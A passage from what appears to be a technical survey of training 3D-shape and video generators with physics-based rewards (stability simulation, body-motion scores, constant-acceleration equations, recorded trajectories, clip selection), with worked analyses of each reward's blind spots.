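These changes are small, but the team had expected a trade-off. To investigate, they made 800 shapes with the original TRELLIS and found no significant correlation between a shape's Chamfer distance and its final tilt.

Chamfer distance can be almost unrelated to whether an object stands. A figure 20 centimetres tall, with a flat base 2 centimetres wide and its centre of mass 10 centimetres up, would fall if it leaned more than 5.7 degrees. A bump of just over 2 millimetres under one edge would make it lean that far. Removing the bump would let the figure stand but barely change the Chamfer distance.

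The choice of objects also made a conflict between accuracy and stability unlikely. The team removed 35 of the 100 models in the test set because they could not stand in their true shape. For the remaining 65, a perfectly accurate shape is also stable. The test therefore includes no objects like a bird in flight or a dancer in mid-leap, which could stand only if their shape differed from the picture.

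Even for objects that should stand, more training made the shapes less accurate after a point. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps of DRO, the share of stable shapes rose from 96.9% to 98.7%, but the Chamfer distance also rose, from 0.0464 to 0.0853. The results in the table come from 4,000 steps. Too much DPO training also damaged the geometry, and the generator eventually began to put flat bases under its objects.

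DRO probably needs closer monitoring than DPO, judging by their formulas. DPO's loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks once the generator clearly favours the stable shape in a pair. The strength of DRO's training signal stays constant, and its loss can fall without limit as the prediction error on unstable shapes grows. DRO also doesn't use the original generator as a reference during training, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

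### Optimising one object at a time

Two earlier methods leave the generator alone and correct each object separately. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas3D*, make objects from text descriptions. Their program renders the shape as pictures, adds noise to them and has an image generator predict the noise, then adjusts the shape to reduce the prediction error. This gives an appearance loss, to which they add physics:

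loss = appearance + λ₁·(rotation after a simulated drop) + λ₂·(instability when tilted) + smoothness terms.

The rotation term requires a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how moving each point on the surface would change the final orientation. An object could satisfy that term alone and still balance only under perfect conditions, like a pencil on its tip. The tilt term is meant to exclude such objects. The program tilts the object slightly in 20 directions and checks whether its centre of mass rises. If the centre of mass falls instead, gravity would pull the object further over. Under random tilts of up to 0.02 radians (about one degree), a goose model made with the tilt term stood in 99 of 100 trials, compared with 71 for the version made without it.

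On 107 prompts, a measure of average tilt over time fell from 0.389 to 0.060. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures of an object match its description, fell from 25.78 to 25.36, so appearance became slightly worse, at least by this measure. Chen and colleagues also tried applying the physics terms only after the appearance was finished, and found that the object could then drift away from its description. When the physics and appearance losses act together, the program can search for a stable shape that still matches the description.

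Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Compatible 3D Object Modeling from a Single Image*, developed a method known as PhysComp, which also allows for bending. A user chooses the material, and the program searches for the object's rest shape, the shape it would have without gravity. The sagging object must satisfy

internal forces(sagged shape, rest shape) = external forces,

where the external forces include gravity. The program treats this equation as a hard constraint, so a closer match to the picture can never make up for violating it. For a plant made of soft material, the program might need to design a straighter stem so that it droops into the pose in the picture.

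Guo and colleagues applied the method to 100 shapes from each of five image-to-3D systems. The share that could stand rose from 7–33%, depending on the system, to 72–92%. The difference between the object and the original picture also fell for all five systems, by 0.001 to 0.007, though this was much less than the variation between objects. They compare the picture with the object after gravity has acted on it, so a shape that sags out of its pose also gets a worse appearance score, and better physics often improves that score automatically.

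Correcting each object separately is slow. Li and colleagues report that Atlas3D took two hours per object and PhysComp an average of 15 minutes, while the tuned TRELLIS took 10 seconds. Of the shapes Atlas3D completed for the 65 test objects, 69.4% were stable, a lower share than with the original TRELLIS. But Atlas3D worked from written captions and used an older method of building shapes, so its physics terms may not be the cause of the lower stability.

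PhysComp was tested on only 11 objects, for which TRELLIS had produced unstable shapes. It completed 46% of its runs within a 30-minute limit, and 80% of the completed shapes were stable, so 37% of all runs produced a stable shape. The stable share was 54.5% for the original TRELLIS and 95.5% after DRO. The time limit may have put PhysComp at a disadvantage, since its developers had reported an average of only 80 seconds per object.

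Atlas3D has the best evidence from real objects. Chen and colleagues 3D-printed eight figures made with the physics terms and eight made without them, from the same descriptions. Ten people tried to stand each figure on a table five times. They succeeded in 92.25% of attempts with the first group and 7% with the second. A remote-controlled robot arm succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts with the first group and 2 of 32 with the second. The 800 human attempts covered only eight designs, but the difference appeared in every design. Guo and colleagues printed three shapes with and without their optimisation, and the results matched their calculations. Li and colleagues show photographs of printed DSO objects but give no success rate.

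### Scenes and brick structures

More recent work applies simulator feedback to several objects at once. *HSImul3R* (2026), which reconstructs people interacting with their surroundings, adapts DSO and makes the label stricter. The object has to stand under gravity, the whole scene has to settle into a stable state, and the person has to touch the object. Without the contact condition, a scene could pass if the chair was stable but the person was sitting in midair beside it.

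*RAPP3R* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs scenes of several objects, trained with rewards for physical plausibility but not directly for stability. The team then ran the scenes in a simulator and counted an object as stable if it moved less than 5 centimetres and turned less than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). The system outperformed two earlier methods, which scored 47% and 82%. The team attributes the gain to fewer collisions and less floating. Because stability was not itself a reward, the gain is less likely to come from exploiting the stability test. The team also used GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, and found that applying it to each object gave more stable scenes than applying it to each scene as a whole.

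In the brick-building system of *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026), the generator places one brick after another, and training scores the finished structure. The rewards cover four things:

- whether bricks overlap
- whether they form one connected structure
- whether they interlock
- whether the result has the requested shape

The shape reward prevents the generator from getting the maximum score by building a plain, solid wall. Earlier systems corrected invalid structures while building them, whereas this one learns to avoid the mistakes during training. Its rewards are based on rules about how bricks fit together. Checking these rules takes less computation than calculating forces, but it only approximates whether a structure would hold.

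### Scoring a body recovered from video

For generated people, the amount of reconstruction depends on the output. The generator in *Re²MoGen* (2026) produces 3D motion directly, so its developers could reward it for avoiding sliding feet, floating bodies and feet below the floor without first interpreting a video. *PhyMotion* has to recover the body from the pixels before it can check similar things. Its three scores, each between 0 and 1, are

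kinematic = 1 − ⅓·(fast joints + self-penetration + joints past their limits),

contact = 1 − ¼·(sliding feet + feet below the floor + floating + imbalance),

dynamic = ⅓·(torque score + ground-force score + effort score).

Every term in brackets also ranges from 0 to 1. The terms are penalties in the first two scores, but higher terms are better in the dynamic score.

Most of the terms are the fraction of the clip during which some quantity passes a limit. The self-penetration term allows for a small overlap, because even a sound body model overlaps itself slightly. There is no penalty when 2% of the body's surface triangles overlap, half the penalty at 11%, and the full penalty at 20%. The imbalance term depends on how far the centre of mass lies outside the area supported by the feet.

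The team describes the force calculations as inverse dynamics in MuJoCo, but the detailed formulas are much simpler. The formulas assume every person weighs 70 kilograms and estimate the ground force from the acceleration of the centre of mass. They penalise a vertical force above three times body weight or a horizontal force above half of body weight. For torque, they multiply each joint's acceleration by the same inertia, whether the joint is an ankle or a hip, and compare the result with a limit for that type of joint.

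A person who drops half a metre and stops within a tenth of a second presses on the ground with about 4.2 times body weight. Such a landing is stiff but possible, and the formula still penalises it. The excessive force would last only about two of the 45 frames in a training clip, so it would lower the dynamic score by less than 0.01. An impossible force that lasted as long would lower the score no more than that. A person who stands still gets the maximum dynamic score, because the body needs no effort and the ground only has to support its weight.

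### Agreement with human raters

The team then tested whether people prefer the clips that score higher. Six raters compared 1,200 pairs of clips, each pair made from the same prompt by two generators. For each pair, they chose the clip with better body structure, better balance and more natural motion, or declared a tie.

The physics scores agreed with the raters' choices about 80% of the time. Most other measures agreed 50% to 66% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The combined physics score had a rank correlation of 0.376 with the raters' judgements, compared with 0.262 for the best alternative, a measure of human anatomy from VBench-2.0, and 0.161 for VideoAlign's preference-based motion score.

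The separate scores mostly matched the questions they were designed for. The contact score had the highest correlation with judgements of balance, and the kinematic score agreed with 82.9% of choices about body structure. The amount of movement in a clip had a correlation of −0.135 with the judgements, so raters tended to favour clips with less movement, as did the annotators described in *Video Generation Models*.

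Excluding ties from the agreement figures probably raised them, as did removing pairs in which both clips already had very high physics scores. In such pairs, the physics score would have been little help in predicting which clip people preferred. The raters were also paid research assistants from the team's own laboratory, who may notice more than the public does.

Errors in recovering the body from video could have made the score useless, so the team ran a separate test with recorded human motion. They distorted the recordings slightly or moderately and scored them directly, then turned them into video, recovered the bodies and scored them again. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.874. The test covers ordinary reconstruction errors but not clips in which the software loses track of the body.

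### Training video generators on the body score

The team used the reward to tune Causal Forcing and FastWan, two fast versions of the video generator Wan with 1.3 billion parameters each. Training took 330 steps and two and a half days on eight processors. The generator made 24 clips for each prompt, and the training program scaled their rewards to values r between 0 and 1.

The training method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to each clip and compares the true velocity with the one predicted by an earlier copy of the network. If e is the difference between them and δ is a scaled version of the change in the network's prediction, the loss simplifies to

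|δ|² − 2·(2r − 1)·(δ·e) + a constant.

The best change for that clip is therefore δ = (2r − 1)·e. Training on a clip moves the network towards reproducing it when r = 1, moves the network away from it when r = 0, and has no effect when r = 0.5. DRO multiplies its error by a similar factor, but here the |δ|² term limits the size of each update. Training also included a KL penalty.

In a further study with 1,487 pairs of clips, raters compared the tuned Causal Forcing with other generators on the same three questions. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. Training raised Causal Forcing's rating from 1553 to 1621. This 68-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons against the untuned version and is far larger than the estimated error in the ratings.

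The tuned generator also scored 17 points higher than Wan 2.2, which has 14 billion parameters and a rating of 1604. This lead is much less certain, since the two ratings have standard errors of about 11 and 13, and it would correspond to winning 52% of comparisons.

To compare physics with preference, the team also trained Causal Forcing on VideoAlign's motion score, using the same settings.

| Measure | Before tuning | Tuned on preference | Tuned on physics |
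|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality (VBench) | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.559 |
| Visual quality (VideoAlign) | 0.575 | 0.912 | 0.720 |
| Motion quality (VideoAlign) | 1.241 | 1.549 | 1.313 |
| Physical common sense (VideoPhy) | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.29 |
| Kinematic score | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| Contact score | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.809 |
| Dynamic score | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.988 |

Training on the preference reward barely changed the three physics scores, and two of them fell slightly. This supports the idea that preference tuning can leave physical errors in place. Training on physics raised all three scores and every measure of appearance in the table. FastWan's aesthetic score also rose after physics training, from 0.504 to 0.522.

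Which version of Causal Forcing looks better depends on the measure. The version tuned on physics has the higher VBench aesthetic score, while the one tuned on preference has a clearly higher VideoAlign visual score. The VideoAlign result may be biased, because the visual score comes from the same family of reward models as the training reward. The Elo study with human raters doesn't resolve this, because it did not include the preference-tuned version. None of its three questions was about beauty, so the 68-point gain is evidence of better human movement, not of a better-looking clip.

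Two things could explain why appearance improved without a reward for it. A limb that passes through a body is physically wrong and ugly, so removing it can raise both the physics and aesthetic scores. The tuned generators also produced less movement, which may have left fewer blurred or distorted frames to lower the aesthetic score. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### What the body score leaves out

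The team also trained separate versions of Causal Forcing on each physics score alone, for 120 steps. Training on contact raised the contact score to 0.772 but lowered the kinematic score from 0.927 to 0.911 and the dynamic score from 0.948 to 0.917. VideoPhy's rating of physical common sense also fell, from 4.06 to 3.74, whereas training on all three scores together raised that rating to 4.12. A generator can get better at one part of physics while getting worse at others, and measuring only contact would have missed the decline.

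Training on human movement had little effect on other subjects. The average score went from 0.657 to 0.654 on VBench's standard prompts and from 0.458 to 0.462 on VBench-2.0. General quality seems not to have suffered, but there is no sign that learning to keep feet on the ground taught the generator much about other physics, such as falling balls or pouring water.

The reward in *PhyMotion* assumes a flat floor. On six recordings of real people climbing stairs, the average contact score was 0.75, and it rose to 0.90 after the team added the shape of the staircase to the simulator. In training on generated video, a program would first have to recover that shape from the clip, and a mistake could make a correct step look wrong. The reward also does not account for the objects that people handle, so it would not penalize a video in which a weightlifter keeps perfect balance while the barbell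 passes through one hand.

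## Experiments that score video by equations of motion or recorded trajectories

The motion of a falling ball is much easier to check than that of a human body. A program that tracks the ball through a clip can compare its path with a known one, or test whether the path fits an equation, without running a simulator on the generated video. Four training experiments between March 2025 and November 2026 used such checks. All four also gave the generator simulated or filmed examples of correct motion, so part of the improvement came from ordinary training on those examples.

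### Fine-tuning on simulated drops

Li and colleagues used the filmed drops in *PISA Experiments* to test a training method as well as existing generators. With Kubric, a program that simulates and renders scenes, they made two-second clips of one to six household objects falling to the ground or onto a small pile. They fine-tuned the generator Open-Sora on these clips in the ordinary way, then trained it further with a reward. In this second stage, the generator continued the first frame of a simulated clip, and a separate network measured either the objects' outlines, the optical flow or the estimated depth in both the generated and simulated versions. The researchers then used the gradient of the difference to update the generator.

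The table shows results on the 361 filmed drops and on simulated drops of objects that were not in the training clips. Path error is the average distance between the centres of the true and generated objects, and overlap is the IoU of their outlines.

| Generator | Path error, filmed | Overlap, filmed | Path error, simulated | Overlap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
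| Fine-tuned on simulated drops | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Then trained on outlines | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Then trained on optical flow | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Then trained on depth | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning cut the path error on filmed drops by 57%, and the flow reward cut the remaining error by another 12%. Even without a reward, the fine-tuned generator had a much lower path error than CogVideoX, the best of the eight existing generators, which scored 0.138. About 5,000 simulated clips were enough for fine-tuning. Open-Sora's earlier training on ordinary video also mattered, because a network trained from random weights on the same clips did not reach comparable results.

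Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Training on outlines raised the overlap between generated and correct outlines but barely changed the path error on filmed drops. Training on optical flow brought the object's centre closer to the correct path, but on unfamiliar simulated objects it cut the outline overlap almost in half.

The fine-tuned generator did worse when objects fell from heights or distances outside the range of the training clips. This suggests that it had learned how drops look under particular conditions more than a general rule for how objects fall.

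### What the constant-acceleration equation accepts

*What about gravity in video generation?* describes NewtonRewards, a method that tests the motion against an equation. If an object has constant acceleration a and the frames are a time Δt apart, then

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + a·Δt and vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + a·Δt.

Subtracting one from the other gives the equation introduced earlier, vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁ = 0. This removes a, so the same equation covers a free fall, a throw and a slide down a ramp, and nobody has to measure the slope or friction.

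Removing *a* from the equation also removes the size and direction of gravity. Velocities of 2, 4 and 6 pixels per frame correctly satisfy the equation, but so do 1, 2 and 3, which describe a ball falling under half the gravity, and −2, −4 and −6, which describe a ball accelerating upwards. A ball that moves at a steady 3 pixels per frame, or doesn't move at all, also has a residual of zero.

### A fixed pixel does not follow the object

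Le and colleagues apply the equation to optical flow across the whole frame. If φₜ(p) is the flow at pixel p between frame t and the next, the penalty is based on

|φₜ₊₁(p) − 2φₜ(p) + φₜ₋₁(p)|².

The three terms refer to the same pixel at three times, but the equation of motion applies to a single object, which may have left that pixel. Suppose an object 10 pixels tall falls in front of a still background at 2, 4 and then 6 pixels per frame. It covers rows 0–9 at the start of the first interval, rows 2–11 at the start of the second and rows 6–15 at the start of the third. The flow is zero wherever the object is absent.

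| Rows | When the object covers them | Second difference of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | First interval only | 2 |
| 2–5 | First and second | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| 6–9 | All three | 2 − 8 + 6 = 0 |
| 10–11 | Second and third | −8 + 6 = −2 |
| 12–15 | Third only | 6 |

Only the four rows that the object covers throughout give the expected zero. Squaring the differences and adding up the rows gives a penalty of 304 for each column of pixels, although the fall is perfect. A motionless object has no penalty, and one falling at half the speed (1, 2 and 3 pixels per frame) has a penalty of 38, an eighth as much, because the strips at the edges are half as wide and the flow in them is half as large before squaring.

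So the penalty favours slow motion. Real optical flow is blurred at the edges of objects, which would change these numbers, but the penalty should still favour slower motion. Averaging the flow inside the object's outline before taking differences would avoid the problem, since the averages here are 2, 4 and 6. After training with the full method, the average flow in the generated clips was 30% lower than before. This is consistent with the penalty favouring slower motion, although the original clips may have contained too much movement.

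Another difficulty is that a correct landing raises the penalty, because the object's acceleration changes abruptly when it hits the floor. A fall from 1.5 metres, the greatest height in the training clips, takes 0.55 seconds, or about 9 of the 32 frames. The published formula does not exclude the landing frames.

### The "mass" term

Le and colleagues call their other term, which compares visual features with those of a simulated clip, mass conservation. The features come from V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, and the penalty is

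average over frames of |features of generated frame − features of simulated frame|².

They reason that an object's appearance indicates its material and therefore its mass, and that heavier objects change their motion more slowly under a given force. But mass has no effect on the acceleration in any of the five motions the method covers. For example, a freely falling object accelerates at g whatever its mass. An object sliding down a ramp at angle θ with friction coefficient μ accelerates at g·(sin θ − μ·cos θ), which also doesn't depend on mass.

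NewtonRewards includes a term that compares whole-frame features of the generated clip with those of a reference clip, and these features can also carry information about where the object is and when. The term is useful because training on the equation's residual alone caused objects to vanish. But NewtonRewards then combines an equation with a reference clip, so good results do not show that the equation would be enough by itself.

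### Results of training on the equation

The team simulated 50,000 training clips, 10,000 for each of five motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, a throw at an angle, and sliding down or up a ramp. They fine-tuned Open-Sora on these clips to continue a video from its first four frames, then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with different rewards. The table shows how much each reward improved the fine-tuned model in tests with heights, speeds and slopes similar to those in the training clips. Negative numbers mean the generator got worse.

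| Reward | Path error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NewtonRewards | 12.39% | 14.78% | 5.87% | 8.46% |
| Equation only | 3.92% | 5.62% | 1.97% | 23.75% |
| Feature matching only | −1.00% | 3.81% | −0.04% | −0.23% |
| PISA, optical flow | 5.10% | 6.88% | −0.25% | 18.12% |
| PISA, depth | 1.73% | 3.90% | −2.97% | −4.23% |
| PISA, outlines | −0.09% | 3.17% | −0.14% | 0.91% |

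The full method improved by 9.75% on average across five measures, the fifth being the distance between outlines. PISA's flow reward comes second among the complete methods, with a published average of 7.61%, although its five individual results average 7.2%.

The full method has the best score on every measure except acceleration, the quantity its equation describes. PISA's flow reward improved acceleration more than twice as much, although it compares flow with a simulated clip and contains no law of motion. The equation alone did best on acceleration, but objects vanished in that version.

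Acceleration error is an awkward measure because it magnifies jitter. If the tracked position has random errors of size s at 16 frames per second, the errors are about 23s in velocity and 627s in acceleration. A reward that only smooths the path can therefore greatly reduce acceleration error while leaving the speed wrong. This could explain how the flow reward improved acceleration by 18% without improving velocity.

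Le and colleagues also tested 5,000 clips with conditions outside the training range, such as higher throws and steeper ramps. The full method improved on fine-tuning alone by 8.60% on average, with improvements of 16.09% in acceleration error and 2.71% in overlap. Its acceleration error was still 5.16, well above the 3.32 that fine-tuning alone achieved under familiar conditions. On PISA's filmed drops, the team reports that NewtonRewards again gave larger gains than PISA's three rewards.

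### Following a recorded path

*PhysRVG*, from January 2026, uses filmed collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling objects as references. The reward is the negative of the trajectory offset, which is

O = average over objects and frames of wₜ·|true position − generated position|.

The weight wₜ is 3 in a frame with a collision, 2 in the frames on either side and 1 elsewhere. A program detects collisions from sudden peaks in acceleration. With equal weights, the generator tended to avoid collisions. However, the weighting lowered the average offset only from 15.41 to 15.03 pixels.

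Reinforcement learning has trouble when the generator can't yet do the task. GRPO rewards the best clip in a group even if they are all poor, so the training signal may have little to do with correct motion. Zhang and colleagues found that the generator kept improving on easy examples while getting worse on hard ones. Their solution is to add imitation when the average offset of a group is too large:

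loss = reinforcement-learning loss + α·imitation loss,

where α is 1 if the group's average offset is above 8 pixels and 0 otherwise. The imitation loss is the ordinary flow-matching loss on the real clip. A lower threshold of 4 pixels kept imitation switched on more often and gave a final offset of 22.39, and a threshold of 12 gave 16.97.

The team started from a version of Wan 2.2 with 5 billion parameters.

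| Training | Average offset (pixels) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162.78 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.27 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the switch | 15.03 | 0.64 |

After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning cut the offset by 63%, a much larger improvement than the reward produced in PISA. The switch added comparatively little. With only about 50 test clips and no published margin of error, the difference between 17.25 and 15.03 could depend on a few clips.

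The drop from 162.78 to 46.27 reflects more than fine-tuning, because the original Wan received one opening frame and the fine-tuned version received five, which show how fast the object is already moving. If a ball rolls at 200 pixels per second in the recording, a generator that sees only one frame could reasonably leave it at rest. Over the 48 generated frames, at 30 frames per second, the ball would be about 163 pixels out of place on average, even though a resting ball breaks no physical law.

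The same problem affects most of the comparison with other generators. Five of the six were given only one frame, including Kling 2.5, which had the lowest offset of the six at 103.22. The sixth, MAGI-1, continues videos and had an offset of 113.42, so more frames do not guarantee a low offset. But none of the six had been trained on these clips or on the offset itself.

Two tests that did not use the offset also favoured the trained generator, by smaller margins. It scored 0.44 for physical common sense on *VideoPhy-2*, compared with 0.41 for Kling 2.5 and 0.21 for the original Wan. On VBench's measure of aesthetic quality, it scored 41.36 and the original scored 37.02, so this reward, like the body-based one in *PhyMotion*, did not make the video uglier by that measure. The reward does not penalize errors in the rest of the scene. Some objects changed colour after a collision, and in one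 clip an extra ball appeared.

### Training the prompt writer and the generator together

*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, dated November 2026, describes CoDance, which is based on Cosmos3-Nano. In Cosmos3-Nano, a vision-language model (the reasoner) takes the opening picture as input and guides a video generator. The reasoner rewrites the user's prompt to describe what should happen physically. For example, if the prompt describes a ball rolling towards a kettlebell with a rubber duck behind it, a useful rewrite would state that the kettlebell stops the ball.

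For each opening picture, the reasoner writes eight prompts and the generator makes eight clips from each prompt. The generator learns from comparing the scores of clips made from the same prompt, and the reasoner learns from comparing the average scores of the eight prompts.

One of the two rewards comes from Physics-IQ Verified. With the same symbols as before for the three overlaps and the pixel error, it is

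r = ¼ · (S + T + W + 1 − E).

Unlike the benchmark's formula, this one uses a single real recording and doesn't divide by the difference between two takes, so pixel error barely affects the reward. If the error falls from 0.010 to 0.005, r rises by 0.00125. In the benchmark, with an error of 0.002 between the two takes, the same improvement raises the score by 0.05, 40 times as much. This may be why reinforcement learning improved all three overlap scores but lowered the pixel-error score from 35.6 to 34.5.

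The other reward follows a grid of points through the real and generated clips. It compares the distances between pairs of points, the moments when the pairs come closest, and where the moving points end up. For the distances, the program uses

1 − ½ · average of ( |d − d\*| + |e^(−d/s) − e^(−d\*/s)| ),

where d is the distance in the generated clip, d\* the distance in the real one and s the spacing of the grid. The exponential term matters mostly near contact. Between touching points and points one grid space apart, it changes from 1 to 0.37, but between five and six spaces it changes by only 0.004. A ball that stops just short of a domino therefore loses more than one that is equally misplaced in an empty part of the scene.

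The training data included about 1,000 clips of physical events from a public collection, 254 clips that the team filmed, and 3,000 of robots. The team first fine-tuned the reasoner and the generator, then compared several ways of applying reinforcement learning. The scores are for Physics-IQ Verified.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano, untuned | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the generator only | 39.3 |
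| Then reinforcement learning for the reasoner only | 42.0 |
| Then the reasoner followed by the generator | 44.2 |
| Then both together (CoDance) | 48.3 |

Training only the generator on the physics rewards improved on fine-tuning by only 1.7 points. Better prompts helped more, and training both parts together helped most. Some errors may arise because the generator has no clear description of what should happen, and a reward for the video alone corrects these only indirectly. Normalising the two rewards separately, as *GDPO* recommends, also mattered, and the joint score without it was 41.3.

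These scores somewhat overstate the improvement in physics, since the reward is largely the benchmark's own metric. The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Luna, which played no part in training, as a judge. It scored CoDance 61.4 out of 100, compared with 42.3 after fine-tuning and 41.9 for Seedance 2.0. But the judge also compares the clip with real recordings, and its formula gives a low score to any clip that departs from the recorded event, so it doesn't test whether CoDance handles other valid outcomes well.

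A robot test gives more independent evidence, because success doesn't depend on overlap with a recording. The researchers trained a controller for each of two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, to turn the video generator's internal features into movements. Over 100 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 14.0% with the untuned model, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 41.5% with CoDance. The rewards therefore seem to have taught the model something more general about how objects interact, not just how to match recordings.

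### Several valid outcomes

The CoDance paper warns that a plausible clip can score badly if it differs from the recording. This applies to every reference trajectory, most of all when the generator starts from a single picture. The paper adds that matching the recording doesn't guarantee correct physics.

A picture may not show an object's size or distance. A cup half a metre above the floor can look the same as a cup twice as large, twice as far away and one metre up. The first takes 0.32 seconds to land and the second 0.45, so both times are correct for the same picture. Li and colleagues found that the range of falling times their generator produced did not match the true range, even though each fall could look accurate.

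A distance-based reward can also favour an outcome that never happens. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge rolls 100 pixels to the left half the time and 100 to the right otherwise. A generator that always shows it rolling left has an error of 0 in half the comparisons and 200 in the rest, an average of 100. One that leaves the ball in the middle also has an average error of 100, so a real outcome gets no higher reward under *PhysRVG*'s offset. With squared distances, leaving the ball in the middle gets a higher reward, because its average error is 10,000 and that of always rolling left is 20,000.

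Overlap avoids this fault because a ball that goes left overlaps fully with half the recordings, while a small enough ball in the middle overlaps with none. CoDance's use of overlap may therefore give it some protection against blurred compromises, but a ball that goes left still gets no credit when the recorded one went right.

More opening frames reduce the uncertainty by showing velocity, but they don't show friction or the exact point of contact. A simulator could help further by producing many outcomes for the same opening, with different masses, speeds and surfaces. The reward would then depend on how closely the generated clip matches the nearest simulated outcome. None of the four experiments did this. The simulated conditions would have to be realistic, or clips could earn a high reward for outcomes that could not follow from the opening frames.

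### Choosing the best of several clips

A learned check does not need a recording of the correct outcome, and a developer can use it without retraining the generator. The generator makes several clips from one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the best score. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2, the network behind the "mass" term, to score the clips.

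V-JEPA 2 learned to predict hidden parts of real videos as features instead of pixels. For each short stretch of a generated clip, it predicts the features of the next frames from those before them. The program then calculates

surprise = average of (1 − cosine similarity of predicted and actual features)

and keeps the clip with the lowest surprise. On Physics-IQ, choosing from 16 clips raised Sora 2's score from 42.3 to 46.4 and Wan 2.2's from 38.3 to 44.4. With MAGI-1 continuing a video, the score rose from 55.2 to 60.3. Two vision-language models that answered a question about plausibility did slightly worse on that task than choosing no clip at all.

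The surprise score is differentiable, so Yuan and colleagues also used its gradient to steer the denoising steps. Steering alone did not improve MAGI-1's score. Steering combined with selection gave a score of 62.0, but each clip took about five times as long to make.

Internò and colleagues compared this method with GEOPHYS, their measure of how erratically features change from frame to frame. Among other quantities, GEOPHYS uses zₜ₊₂ − 2zₜ₊₁ + zₜ, where zₜ is the list of features for frame t. This is an acceleration in feature space rather than in the picture. For each prompt, both methods chose from the same 16 MAGI-1 clips.

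| Selection method | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 surprise | 62.3 |
| GEOPHYS | 64.5 |
| Best possible choice | 72.9 |

V-JEPA 2 achieved 54% of the possible gain and GEOPHYS 63%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the starting point, since the two papers report scores of 55.2 and 50.0 for MAGI-1 without selection. The published results for three other generators are harder to trust because the overlap scores are identical for all three.

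These selectors have blind spots similar to those of the constant-acceleration equation. Among the methods that Internò and colleagues compared, those with higher Physics-IQ scores tended to choose clips with less movement (a correlation of about −0.87). They interpret this as the removal of spurious motion. That is plausible because Physics-IQ penalises movement that the real clip lacks, but the methods could also be removing some necessary motion.

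GEOPHYS also gives a clip the same score when it plays backwards. This is harmless for a ball in flight, since a reversed throw is another possible throw, but it is a serious fault for a glass breaking or water pouring from a jug. The constant-acceleration equation has the same symmetry because reversing the clip only changes the sign of the residual, which squaring removes.

On prompts from *VideoPhy*, selection with steering raised the share of MAGI-1 clips that passed an automatic physics test from 25.0% to 33.1%. The share that matched the text fell from 54.4% to 44.8%, because V-JEPA 2's surprise does not take the text description into account. On 100 of these prompts, human raters were almost evenly divided on which clip matched the text better. They preferred the selected clip for physics in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties and for visual quality in 57%, so they evidently did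 not have to give up visual quality for better physics.

Selection also depends on the generator producing a good clip. If 5% of its clips show a correct collision, a set of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 15%, and even a perfect selector cannot raise it. Training can increase the share of correct clips, but it optimises against the check much more heavily than choosing among 16 clips does.

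### Energy and momentum as rewards

None of these four training experiments rewarded conservation of energy or momentum, although NewtonRewards has a term called "mass conservation". Other training runs may have done so. Benchmarks such as Morpheus already measure conservation, and GRPO could use those measurements as rewards even if they aren't differentiable.

An energy reward could catch some errors that the constant-acceleration equation accepts. For example, if a ball dropped from 1 metre falls under half the real gravity, its kinetic and potential energy after half a metre add up to 7.36 joules per kilogram instead of 9.81. Detecting the loss requires a known scale in metres, because in pixels a fall under weak gravity can look like a normal fall further away. Simulated training scenes provide that scale, but most videos don't.

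Checking momentum would be useful in collisions, where acceleration isn't constant. Suppose a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest. If both then move off at 2 metres per second in the first ball's original direction, the total momentum has doubled, and the check detects the error. But if the first ball passes through the second and continues at the same speed, energy and momentum don't change, so checking them would miss the error. A reward based on these laws would also have to check that solid objects don't pass through each other.

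## Experiments that train on physics and preference together

*PhyMotion* trained one copy of a video generator on a physics reward and another on a preference reward, but no copy on both. Training a copy on both would show whether a physics reward still works while another reward favours attractive clips. None of the experiments below combines a simulator's score with a separate preference reward. Most mix physics and appearance in a single set of comparisons and use vision-language models, people or real footage to determine which clip has better physics.

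### A learned physics score

Wang, Wang and Li (2025), in *PhysCorr*, describe their method as "dual-reward" training, but both rewards are parts of one physics score:

score = σ(λ)·consistency + (1 − σ(λ))·mechanics.

Consistency is the average similarity of image features between neighbouring frames, rescaled so that an average clip scores 0 and a clip one standard deviation above average scores 1. For mechanics, a language model uses the prompt to write an easy question and a harder one about the motion, and a small vision-language model answers them from the clip. A clip gets 0 if it fails the easy question, 0.5 if it passes only the easy one and 1 if it passes both. The team fitted the score, including the weight λ, to people's plausibility ratings of about 3,000 clips.

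The consistency term favours still clips because identical frames have the highest possible similarity. Training starts with λ = 0, which weights the two terms equally. At that setting, a clip gains as much from being one standard deviation steadier than average as from passing both mechanics questions instead of failing both. Fitting to human ratings can change this balance, but raters may also favour clips with little motion.

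To tune a generator, the team made four clips for each of 108 prompts and trained with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clip in each set. They gave some pairs more weight than others:

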